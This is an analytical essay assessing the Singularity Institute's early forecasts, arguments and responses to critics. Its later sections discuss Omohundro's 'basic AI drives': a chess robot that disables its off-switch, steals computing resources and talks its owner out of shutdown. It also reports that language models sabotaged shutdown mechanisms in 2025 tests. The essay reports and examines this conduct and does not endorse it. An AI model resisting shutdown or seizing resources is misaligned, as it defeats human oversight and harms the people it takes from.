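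The two posts support him on the main point. In them, Yudkowsky admits to trusting a superintelligence to be moral and to not taking failure seriously. Both are errors about danger, and admitting them is somewhat flattering to Yudkowsky, because saying that his design would have killed everyone implies that it might have worked.

Yudkowsky's own admissions partly undercut that reading, so Garfinkel's objection is a little too strong. His verdict on the 1997 proposals applied only insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, so it was a judgment on their quality as well as their safety. In 2008 he also said he was not ready to write code, which took back the impression the newsletter had given in 2004, though he didn't mention it. But in these admissions he did not compare his old promises with the results. The clearest example is his target dates for a seed AI, and another is the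 2004 claim of a nearly complete framework.

The disavowal's 2003 cut-off covers the plan, *Creating Friendly AI* and Flare, which critics quote most readily because they are the most colourful, but it leaves out the newsletter. By his own account, Yudkowsky had understood the danger in late 2002. Eighteen months later, his institute was still advertising a theory close to completion and a team of two, so it had not yet applied what he learned about danger to its view of its own competence.

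The 2008 posts still deserve some credit because he told his readers that his own early designs could have been deadly, which is harder than adopting a careful tone. The credit applies mainly to his claim about goals, which he reached against his own earlier hopes. It applies less to his claim about the institute, where he mostly stopped repeating the boast.

### The score

The scores below run from 0 to 3 and cover only claims of ability. A 0 means the authors claimed no more than they had shown, and a 3 means they claimed far more, with little to offset it. The scores are judgments, and another reader might change any of them by a point.

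| Date | Stakes | Ability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | Extreme | 2 | Private team to build a seed AI and "Earth needs Flare", offset by open admissions of doubt and requests for comments |
| End of 2005 | Extreme | 3 | First general AI from a team of two, resting on unpublished theory, offset a little by the end of Flare and the promise to prove safety first |
| End of 2009 | Extreme | 1 | Research and recruitment in place of building, and public confession of past errors, though not of failed forecasts |

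The middle period scores worst because by 2005 the institute was claiming more than it had in 2001 and showing less of its reasoning. An observer then had good grounds to give the claim about the institute almost no credence, and to be somewhat more doubtful of the claim about speed. By the end of 2009 there was much less to mark down, partly because Yudkowsky had become more careful and partly because the institute no longer claimed to be nearly ready to build anything.

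## Did the early writings make predictions that could be tested?

The institute attached dates to its claims about its own ability, so an observer could check them without judging anyone's talent. Between 1999 and 2001, Yudkowsky named several years by which he expected nanotechnology or superhuman AI. All of those years have passed, and neither technology arrived on time. His early predictions were testable, so they avoided the worst fault on Baez's index, which is making no testable predictions.

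### The dated forecasts

In January 1999 Yudkowsky warned the Extropians list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He thought researchers would naively release their results and somebody would then reduce the Earth to grey goo, a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch. But he also called nanotechnology a wild card that might come into play at any time or never, so no outcome could have shown he was wrong about the timing.

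Yudkowsky was more exact in an essay from about the same time, which Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", three years sooner than the date he attributed to Drexler. His evidence was that laboratories could already position single atoms and make proteins to order. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain, so he wanted the Singularity to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. The forecast was easy to test, because it had an end date about eleven years off and nobody could have overlooked the arrival of nanotechnology.

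Yudkowsky's dates for AI were partly forecasts and partly wishes. In September 1999 he predicted that AI researchers would succeed in 2020 if he was not running things, and said he wanted it done by 2005. A month later, *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky 1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which nothing much happened until 2007. He explained the same day that he meant no technology would be big enough to disturb the world order. The timeline then had the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, announcing in July 2007 that it was testing an AI.

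In his plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and preferred 2005, but he wrote that this was "not the most likely date". He chose it as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. The target therefore came from his guess about nanotechnology, not from an estimate of how hard AI was, and missing a target is weaker evidence of bad judgment than missing a forecast. An observer who read only the announcement would have missed this qualification, because it gave the target date simply as 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

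Yudkowsky's boldest forecast was from 2001. Garfinkel quotes him as predicting that the institute's "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but does not name the document. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in the anonymous online archive Boys Who Cried AI, gives the same years but has the "final stage of seed AI, going critical" instead. If both are quoting the same sentence, at least one quotation is inexact, and it is unclear where the sentence first appeared.

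The dates themselves are better supported, because Yudkowsky gave much the same ones on the Extropians list in early 2001. When another member joked that 2008 would come before he had retired or paid off his mortgage, Yudkowsky advised him to keep paying, since the range extended to 2020. But he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" and told him he could rely on that.

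| Date | Forecast or claim | Source | By the end of 2009 | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with misuse almost certain | Essay quoted by Garfinkel | One year left and no sign of it | Wrong |
| September 1999 | AI by 2020 without his help; he would like 2005 | Yudkowsky, list message | 2005 missed, 2020 still open | Wrong |
| October 1999 | Hope: no world-changing technology before 2007, then the institute tests an AI | Yudkowsky, list message | Right about the quiet years, wrong about the test | Same |
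| January 2000 | Target: seed AI by 2010, with 2005 "being preferable" | Yudkowsky, the plan | 2005 missed, 2010 out of reach | Missed |
| Early 2001 | Singularity expected around 2008, possibly as late as 2020; 2025 safe to rely on | Yudkowsky, list message | 2008 missed | Wrong |
| 2001 | Institute's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Quoted by Garfinkel | Central guess nearly expired | Wrong |
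| April 2004 | Smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades" | Institute text in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* | Open | No end date |
| May 2004 | Seed AI theory nearly complete, software project to follow | Supporters' newsletter | No software; Yudkowsky not ready to write code in 2008 | Wrong |

The only correct prediction was that the period before 2007 would be uneventful, and most people would have predicted that. The speed claim that Yudkowsky defended in the 2008 debate is not included because he attached no year to it.

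### What an observer could see at each date

At the end of 2001 no deadline had arrived, so no forecast could be marked wrong, but the dates had moved. One man remembered Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Bringing the date closer counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because it meant an earlier test, whereas repeatedly postponing it would have avoided one. But he had no working program to justify the jump from 2025 to 2008, which suggests that his estimate depended mostly on how well he thought his own theory was going.

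An observer could check progress before 2010. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky listed what had to happen before work on the AI could start. The institute would get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for very intelligent engineers to begin on it, find money and engineers, and then hire them. The tax exemption came within months. In September 2008, more than seven years after he wrote the list, the institute still lacked the detailed design, and Yudkowsky said he was not ready to write code.

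By the end of 2005 the preferred date had passed and the institute had dropped Flare. The main forecast, for 2008 or 2010, was still open. In December 2004 Yudkowsky had also mentioned on the SL4 list that he had earlier been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He deserves some credit for withdrawing a belief that no event had forced him to give up, though the retraction did not affect his dates.

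By the end of 2009 the predictions had a bad record. The institute had not tested an AI in 2007, and the prediction for 2008 had also failed. Nobody was close to building the devices Yudkowsky feared, and the institute was not building a seed AI.

This should have weakened the four claims by very different amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute able to build the first safe system had a 50% chance of having some AI code running by the end of 2009, and that one without the ability had a 5% chance. Having no code then roughly halves the odds of the institute claim, multiplying them by 50/95. The drop should be smaller given the promise to prove safety first, since a capable but careful group might also have held back. For the possibility claim, suppose that a believer gave a 3% chance that machines would surpass people by 2009. When they did not, the odds of the claim should have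 fallen by only 3%.

In his forecasts about both nanotechnology and AI, Yudkowsky expected a sudden, decisive change and expected it too soon. These errors are indirect evidence against the speed claim, which is also his forecast of sudden change. An observer who had relied on his judgment for that claim had good reason to rely on it less.

### Garfinkel's list

Garfinkel drew up his list in 2022, so he had more to choose from than anyone in 2009. He regarded two of the six items as fairly clear-cut, the 1999 nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 forecast that the institute's own team might build a general AI by about 2010. He called three others more disputable. These were the extreme position Yudkowsky took in 2008 on how suddenly AI would advance, his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, and his later reliance on arguments from the mathematics of rational choice.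 The last item was that Yudkowsky had not acknowledged the others. By the end of 2009, too little time had passed for the 2008 position to be proved wrong.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey "would surely give a more positive impression". He thought the selection was fair because many readers already had great respect for Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes. He conceded that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he last revised the nanotechnology essay. He still counted it because Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about the subject and the essay's view resembled his later belief that AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

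In a later comment, Garfinkel explained that he had meant the examples to match the beliefs that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. This makes the list more useful than a collection of Yudkowsky's worst remarks, because the guesses a person builds an institute on matter more than his stray ones. The two clear-cut failures would belong on any fair list for that reason. But Garfinkel had already formed the impression the list supports when he made it, and the list doesn't show how often Yudkowsky was right about other things.

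One critic replied in the comments that nobody could write a similar post about most other people in the field, because they had made no big claims that could be scored. On this view, a mixed record is "the price of entry" to a new subject, and counting misses rewards people who keep quiet. Garfinkel answered that he was asking how much weight to give Yudkowsky's probabilities, not disputing his originality.

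The critic has a point, since making no forecast should not score better on this marker than making a clear one that missed. But an observer in the 2000s could also compare Yudkowsky's forecast with other bold ones. Vinge had given a window of 2005 to 2030, and Bostrom had argued for the first third of the century. Both windows were wide, but they had end dates, and neither had closed by the end of 2009. Vinge stood by his in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a conference talk. An observer could reasonably have thought that Vinge and Bostrom had judged dates better than Yudkowsky.

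### Why the dates disappeared

By April 2004, some of the institute's public writing no longer named a specific decade. In its description of itself that month, it promised superhuman intelligence in "the next few years or decades". In May 2006, when a member of the SL4 list remarked that Yudkowsky was very sceptical of predictions, Yudkowsky replied that popular futurism was in too bad a state for him to repair and that he had more important things to do. By 2010, he and his colleagues said they were not highly confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades.

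He may simply have become better calibrated, meaning that his confidence came to match how often such forecasts come true. His own dates had been failing, and other people's were no better, so admitting ignorance was more accurate than naming a year. Armstrong and Sotala later examined 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

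Yudkowsky gave his own reason much later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which imagines a conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected human-level AI around 2010. The character Eliezer tells Moravec that the answers people want about the future usually depend on causes with many steps and many inputs, so guessing one of the facts correctly does not help them much. This is a sound objection to Moravec's date, and it applies equally to the dates Yudkowsky himself once preferred, 2008 or 2010.

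A less charitable observer would say that Yudkowsky was avoiding the test. A forecast of "the next few years or decades" cannot be proved wrong in any particular year, and the institute could go on raising money for an event that might always be near. The institute was also less uncertain about its own progress. In May 2004, a month after the blogger copied that phrase, it told its supporters that its theory of seed AI was nearly complete. If it did not know in which decade the event would come, it had little basis for thinking its own work was almost done. Someone who has become more careful would normally say which of his earlier forecasts had failed, and Yudkowsky did not do this in his confessions of 2008.

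The timing is some evidence that he did not make his forecasts vaguer to avoid being proved wrong. He was using the vaguer language at least four years before 2008, the earlier of his two predicted dates. He probably became more careful about when somebody would build a superhuman AI, and only later about whether his own group could. An observer should have welcomed the vaguer forecast for the possibility claim, but for the institute claim it was a poor substitute for explaining what had gone wrong.

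The institute could have made testable predictions even if it was unsure which decade advanced AI would arrive in. It could have published odds, such as a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2060, or forecast smaller steps in AI research over the next two or three years. An observer could then have checked dozens of small forecasts without waiting for advanced AI to arrive.

### What could anyone have tested?

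Nobody could test all of the claim about goals without a superhuman machine, and such a test might be fatal. But the claim includes smaller ones that a programmer in 2005 could have tested on an ordinary computer.

The easiest prediction to test was that a program told to maximize a score would often do so in a way its designer did not want. Douglas Lenat had already reported an example in the 1980s from his program Eurisko, in which one rule earned a very high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' successes. Researchers could have tested this by running many such programs on many objectives, counting how often it happened, and checking whether it happened more as the programs became better at searching.

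A programmer could also have tested whether a program that learned its goal from examples would still pursue what its teacher meant in unfamiliar conditions. It would have been harder to run an informative test of whether programs with very different goals tend to gather the same resources, because the experimenter decides which resources are useful in a toy world, and a sceptic could fairly say that the result had been built in.

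None of these experiments would have settled whether Yudkowsky's hopes in 2001 or his fears in 2008 about a superhuman AI's goals were justified, because programs then had no concept of a person. A positive result in a toy world was likely whether or not the claim about goals was true. If the chance of a positive result was 95% when the claim was true and 80% when it was false, getting one would have raised the odds of the claim by only about a fifth.

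The institute does not appear to have run any experiments of this kind in the 2000s. The closest were the AI-box experiments of 2002, in which Yudkowsky played a captive AI trying to talk a human jailer into releasing it. He never published the transcripts, which a hostile wiki article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, criticizes.

Cheap experiments would have changed the odds only a little, but they would have given AI researchers results to repeat and argue about. Yudkowsky himself later proposed something similar for the speed claim. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he suggested that each side write down how much extra intelligence it expected a given investment to yield, so that it could say which versions of its theory were already refuted by historical evidence. That evidence included human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs. Nearly all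 of it was available in 2008, and an observer could have asked both sides for the same thing then.

### The score

These scores again run from 0 to 3. A 0 means the authors made clear forecasts and acknowledged the results, and a 3 means they made no claims that could be proven wrong in time to matter.

| Claim | End of 2001 | End of 2005 | End of 2009 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | Dates up to 2020 gave way to "years or decades" |
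| Speed | 3 | 3 | 2 | No numbers in 2001, a definite scenario by 2008 |
| Goals | 3 | 3 | 3 | No experiments and no forecast short of catastrophe |
| Institute | 0 | 1 | 2 | Specific dates, which then passed without an account of why |

The goals claim has the worst score, a 3, but this should hardly change its odds of being true, because even sound forecasters would have struggled to offer an early test of it. The 2 for the institute claim understates the damage to that claim, because it covers only how the forecasts were handled. The missed dates were also direct evidence that the institute could not do what it had promised.

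## Did the arguments give a mechanism, or avoid giving one?

Without an early test of the goals claim, a careful observer had to judge it by its mechanism, the account of how a machine with a harmless purpose would come to kill people. By the end of 2008, two of the claim's defenders had together supplied all the steps. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), the draft of a chapter published in 2008, discussed what goals a machine might have. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, discussed what a machine would do to achieve them. Omohundro put the paper online in November 2007 and presented it at a conference the next March.

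### The argument as it stood by 2008

Yudkowsky began by explaining why people are bad at imagining minds unlike their own. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each gene, only about one animal in a thousand will carry all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complicated machinery only out of genes that nearly every member of a species already has, which is why human brains are so alike. Nothing makes AIs alike in this way. Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot, and he thought two AIs might differ more than a person does from a petunia.

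He also cited a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. The subjects still treated the computer as rather like a person, which is a reason to distrust intuitions about machines, including the intuition that a powerful one would be hostile.

A critic could reply that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and adopt it as its goal. Yudkowsky believed something similar in 2000, but by 2006 he argued that a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred people not to die. Philosophers later named the idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Critics have disputed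 this step less than the others. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of his argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Showing that a machine might have any goal does not show that it would do harm. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it could. He called this the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", after the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. His first serious example was the claim that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. He also told readers to "resist the temptation to spread quantifiers over all possible minds", meaning that they should avoid claims about what every AI will do.

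Omohundro made exactly that kind of claim. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would develop certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, protect their goals, avoid destruction and gather resources. With his paper added to Yudkowsky's chapter, the full argument for the goals claim ran roughly as follows:

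1. People can build very capable machines with all sorts of goals, and being capable does not make a machine kind.
2. A machine that can plan ahead will protect whatever goal it has.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and has more resources.
4. People need many of the same resources and might switch the machine off, so it will come into conflict with them unless its goal takes their welfare into account.
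5. It is hard to write such a goal correctly, and a powerful machine would not let its builders fix a mistake.

### How a chess robot becomes a thief

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation in Memphis, works through the example of a chess-playing robot. An earlier speaker had discussed military robots and joked that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that chess machines could be dangerous too.

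Some invented numbers make his reasoning easier to check. Suppose the robot has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and the score is the number of games it wins from now on. It always picks the action with the highest expected score. If it keeps running, it will win 10,000 more games, but there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 99% of 10,000, or 9,900. If it disables the switch, it loses the time it needed to win five games and scores 9,995, so it chooses that.

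In general, disabling the switch pays whenever

p × N > c

where p is the chance that the owner switches the robot off, N is the number of games it would otherwise win, and c is the number of games it gives up to prevent this. The formula would be the same if the robot were counting paperclips or digits of pi, which is the sense in which Omohundro thought the drive universal.

The same reasoning explains why the robot would steal. If taking over a neighbour's computer would let it win 500 more games, its score rises by 500. The neighbour's loss subtracts nothing, because the utility function does not mention neighbours. Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, and said that it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Even a friendly owner could be a threat to it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal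 drives* (2013) describes someone who tries to change the robot's utility function so that it plays checkers as well. Playing checkers would take time away from winning at chess, so the present utility function scores the change as a loss.

Small changes to the example remove the harm. If the robot counts only the game in progress, N is 1. With a one in ten thousand chance of a switch-off during the game, disabling the switch gains a ten-thousandth of a win, so it is rarely worth the trouble. If the designer subtracts 1,000 points for tampering with the switch, tampering scores 8,995 and doing nothing scores 9,900, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since a drive is a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it. But he expected patches to fail against a clever machine, which would treat each barrier as a problem to solve. For example,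 the robot could avoid the penalty by talking its owner out of using the switch.

An observer who worked through the example would learn that an ordinary chess score is an unsafe goal for a powerful planner, but not that every goal is unsafe or that a powerful chess machine has to be this sort of planner. Deep Blue was not one, because it chose among legal chess moves and had no information about its own power supply.

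### Why the authors named no design

In 2008 nobody knew what kind of program would lead to powerful AI, so an argument about only one kind would have been useless if researchers succeeded with another. Omohundro said in Memphis that he did not care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because "they are all subject to the same kinds of pressures". He meant the pressure to avoid losses caused by inconsistent preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar each time to move to the city he prefers. After three moves he is back where he started and three dollars poorer. Economists have proved that an agent which avoids every such trap must behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would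 find and remove its own inconsistencies, and so would become such an agent whatever its original design.

The best defence of this approach is that science often predicts an outcome without knowing the details. Yudkowsky's example was a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He could not predict a single turn, but he could predict that they would arrive. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats two later versions of the point. An ice cube will melt in a cup of water although nobody can track its molecules, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you although you cannot foresee its moves. Thermodynamics has many results like the one about the ice cube, and engineers can use them without tracking every molecule.

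The comparison with thermodynamics is partly fair, but physicists stated the conditions under which its laws hold and checked them on a huge number of engines, gases and chemical reactions. An ice cube melts in warm water, for example, but not in water cold enough to freeze. Stockfish's victory is predictable because we know it plays to win, just as Yudkowsky knew where his friend was driving. Each of these predictions depends on knowing where the system is headed. The arguments about AI were meant to apply to machines whose goals were unknown, and nobody had observed such a machine.

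Critics object that nobody can check a claim about every AI design. A programmer could have examined any AI from 2008 and found no sign of the drives, but a defender could always have replied that the program was not advanced enough.

Yudkowsky's argument was easier to check when he did discuss a particular design. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had proposed building machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and have that happiness as their basic goal. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept tiny pictures of smiley faces, in which case a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network.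 An observer could follow both sides, and a programmer could have tested part of the dispute by training a network on smiling faces and showing it drawings of smiley faces.

Yudkowsky's main real-world illustration of this sort of failure was weaker. He told the story of an Army neural network that had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of finding tanks, but admitted in a note that he had found no first-hand report of it.

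### What each step needs

The observer could still test the general argument by asking, at each step, what kind of machine would make it true.

The claim that goals and intelligence are independent needs little argument. A programmer can reverse the scoring in a chess program so that it searches just as hard for ways to lose, which shows that skill and purpose are separable in at least one kind of program. The example doesn't show how often designers would get the purpose wrong. Neither does the range of possible minds, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Yudkowsky pointed out that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car, yet Toyota makes working cars by the million. Builders need more than luck to hit such a small target, and whether skill is enough depends on whether they can test, fail and try again.

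A machine will protect its goal only if it represents that goal, foresees what later versions of itself will do, and judges them by the goal it has now. Omohundro listed three exceptions. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, later a co-author of the institute's 2010 paper, a machine adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows this to its rivals so that they will leave it alone. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds exceptions to the drive for resources, such as a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. People are a harder case for the argument than these unusual machines, because they are the only known general intelligence, and their goals change with age, company and religion without much resistance. Omohundro did use people as evidence for the drive to self-improvement, citing an $8 billion industry that caters to it, but buying a self-help book is very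 different from rewriting one's own brain.

The drives to survive and gather resources need the most support, and the theorem about utility functions does not give them enough. It shows only that a consistent agent behaves *as if* it maximizes something. A robot that always lets its owner switch it off can also be consistent, because one can describe it as maximizing the number of times it obeys. The chess robot was dangerous because its utility function scored the future of the world over a long period and ignored how the robot behaved along the way. Consistency does not require a utility function of that kind, so Omohundro needed an extra assumption, which he did not argue for separately.

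The machine must also look for solutions in the whole world. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its programmers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to guard its power supply. This is right about programs like Deep Blue, but it is a weaker objection to a robot that plans its movements around a house, because such a robot has to know something about the world to do its job.

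The predicted conflict with people requires an AI strong enough to win without losing too much. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, listed a doubt about this step that others had already raised. People are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes, don't care about their welfare and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. Karnofsky thought people might even prefer an honest deal with mosquitoes if one were possible. An AI with such a small advantage over people might also prefer to bargain.

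The last step, that builders could not fix a mistake, depends on a sudden jump in ability. Gradual improvement would give builders time to catch a badly written goal, because the robot would first misbehave while it was still weak enough to stop. If one machine goes from harmless to unbeatable within weeks, builders may have no chance to correct the first serious mistake. Garfinkel pointed out in his 2022 review that the classic case relied on such a jump. Karnofsky had raised the same objection ten years earlier, adding that nobody seemed to have argued publicly that the jump was likely. That was too harsh, since Yudkowsky had argued for it in the chapter and in the debate with Hanson. But a reader who doubted the speed claim had good reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, even if the rest of the goals claim was sound.

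### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's main objection was to the assumption that a powerful AI would have goals. His example was Google Maps, which was far better than he was at planning a route. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and then the user decides what to do. He called this kind of program a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would carry out the highest-scoring action itself. Karnofsky wrote that almost all software ran as a tool, and he thought people should expect the same of advanced AI. He saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, since it isn't instructed to bring about any result.

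Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro's paper begins by defining AI as an agent. Omohundro wrote that to call a system an artificial intelligence is to say that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". A proof that all AIs have certain drives is much less impressive if "AI" already means an agent. An observer in 2009 could have found this definition without Karnofsky's help.

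Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea in his August 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued there that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and pick the right answer out of a vast number of wrong ones. Karnofsky found this vague and was right that it did not answer his point. A route planner also picks one answer out of many, but it does not try to stop anyone from closing the program.

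Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director in 2012, said after Karnofsky showed him a draft that the institute had never clearly addressed the tool objection in writing. He and Yudkowsky then published replies arguing that a tool AI would have its own safety problems, and that comparing tools with other designs was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. The institute also thought people were wrong to assume it was set on building a self-improving agent, but it had given them that impression by announcing plans in 2000 and again in 2004 to build a self-improving AI.

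The institute was right that tools are not automatically safe. Suppose someone asks a tool for the plan that would win the most chess games, and the best plan includes taking over other people's computers. The tool would only recommend the plan, but the user would be protected only if he understood its summary. That is easy for a route to the airport but might be very hard for a plan of ten thousand steps. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, since on Karnofsky's own account the two differ only in their final instruction. He accepted that people might make this change to get ahead of their rivals, but answered that people that reckless would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either.

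The objection therefore makes the goals claim conditional without refuting it. If people build a capable machine that plans in the real world to achieve a long-term goal, the machine will tend to protect itself and take resources unless its designers prevent it. This is still a fairly strong claim. An observer could have accepted most of it in 2009, but would have had to estimate separately how likely people were to build such a machine. There was some evidence that they would. Speakers at Omohundro's conference were discussing military robots, and the institute had spent years trying to build such a machine.

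### Compared with the usual crank theory

A typical crank offers a detailed mechanism that conflicts with a well-tested general principle. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine has drawings of every wheel and magnet, but physicists reject the machine without finding the faulty part because conservation of energy rules out every such design. An argument that covers all designs is therefore not a sign of a crank. Yudkowsky and Omohundro also argued in general terms, but their arguments lacked the long record of tests that supports conservation of energy.

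In other respects their work compares well with the theories Gardner and Baez had in mind. They defined their new terms. Omohundro relied on a standard theorem that readers could look up, listed exceptions to his own claims and thanked the person who had pointed one of them out. Yudkowsky thanked Hanson and Hibbard, both of whom disagreed with him, for comments on his draft. A crank's theory tends to require accepting or rejecting the whole, but here a reader could reject the claim about resources and keep the one about goals.

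In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced his case to the remark that a machine whose goal is good chess should avoid being turned off, since it plays no chess when it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, while audience members at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object. This was one bad sign, because someone who thinks a child can see his point and experts cannot may have stopped asking whether the experts are objecting to a different step. Some of them probably were, since the sentence begins with "If your goal is", and the disputed part was whether a machine would have such a goal.

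The scores below use the same scale as before. A 0 is for an argument with each step set out and the weakest identified, and a 3 is for a conclusion with no account of how it would come about.

| Claim | End of 2001 | End of 2005 | End of 2009 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | Estimates of the brain's computing power, but little on how to write the software |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | Self-improvement described early, defended in detail only in 2008 |
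| Goals | 2 | 2 | 1 | Scattered stories until 2006, then clear steps that took an agent for granted |
| Institute | 2 | 3 | 3 | Some published design work in 2001, then an unpublished theory, then no design |

### A check against trained language models

Later evidence fits the conditional version of the goals claim better than the universal one. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether language models would let people shut them down. According to Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown, and Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did similar things. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that the models disobeyed far more often when told they would never run again, as Omohundro's reasoning predicts, since only a permanent shutdown would stop a system from ever pursuing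 its goal again. No one had written a survival goal into these systems. But the models resisted only some of the time, and Palisade thought the final stages of training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident. The models may also have been copying the many human characters in their training text who try to stay alive. Neither explanation requires a machine that maximizes a utility function, so the tests are stronger evidence that a trained system can resist shutdown without anyone intending it than that every sufficiently advanced system will.

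## Did the Singularity Institute answer its critics?

When an author sets out an argument in steps, critics can attack each step, and a careful observer can see how the author responds. By the time he debated Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky had been arguing with critics in public for years, mostly on mailing lists.

### Hibbard and the SL4 list

Bill Hibbard was the most persistent early critic. On 9 May he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) to SL4 and another mailing list, raising four objections. First, he thought the institute ignored politics. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and build them to seek profit or power, unless a public movement forced the introduction of regulation. Second, he complained that the guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could interpret them to suit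 itself. Third, he argued that only an AI that was already superintelligent could apply the definition of friendliness, and that the definition did not say what should guide the AI until then. Fourth, he thought the institute relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities as evidence comes in) and neglected learning from experience.

Yudkowsky replied to all four points that same night. He largely conceded the second and third. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete", said it was alarming that he did not have the full specification, and agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it explained how to teach the AI. He did not concede the fourth, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine, though he added that he could be wrong.

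Yudkowsky's weakest answer was on politics. He found it hard to believe that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or power, and he expected that anyone less capable would destroy the world by accident. He had once believed that a superintelligence would be moral because it was intelligent. By 2003 he no longer believed this about machines, but he was making a very similar assumption about programmers, that those skilled enough to build a Friendly AI were unlikely to misuse it.

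Yudkowsky did make the disagreement easier to follow. He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's case for regulation needed, such as that all AI projects would improve at about the same rate and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe, and he rejected all six. Later that month Ben Goertzel suggested to them both that the main issue was whether AI would take off suddenly or gradually. This was a good diagnosis, because regulators would have time to learn from mistakes only if progress was gradual. Yudkowsky's dismissal of regulation therefore depended on the claim that AI would take off suddenly. In his reply to Hibbard, he did not argue for that claim but cited part of his own 2002 paper.

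On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail for a government to enforce it, that would make a safe outcome more likely. He said no supporter of regulation had met this challenge so far. Hibbard replied that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, but he wrote a draft regulation when the institute asked for one. The challenge was fair, and the draft was at least an attempt to meet it.

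The tone then got worse. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. He later wrote that the institute's contempt for the public reminded him of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

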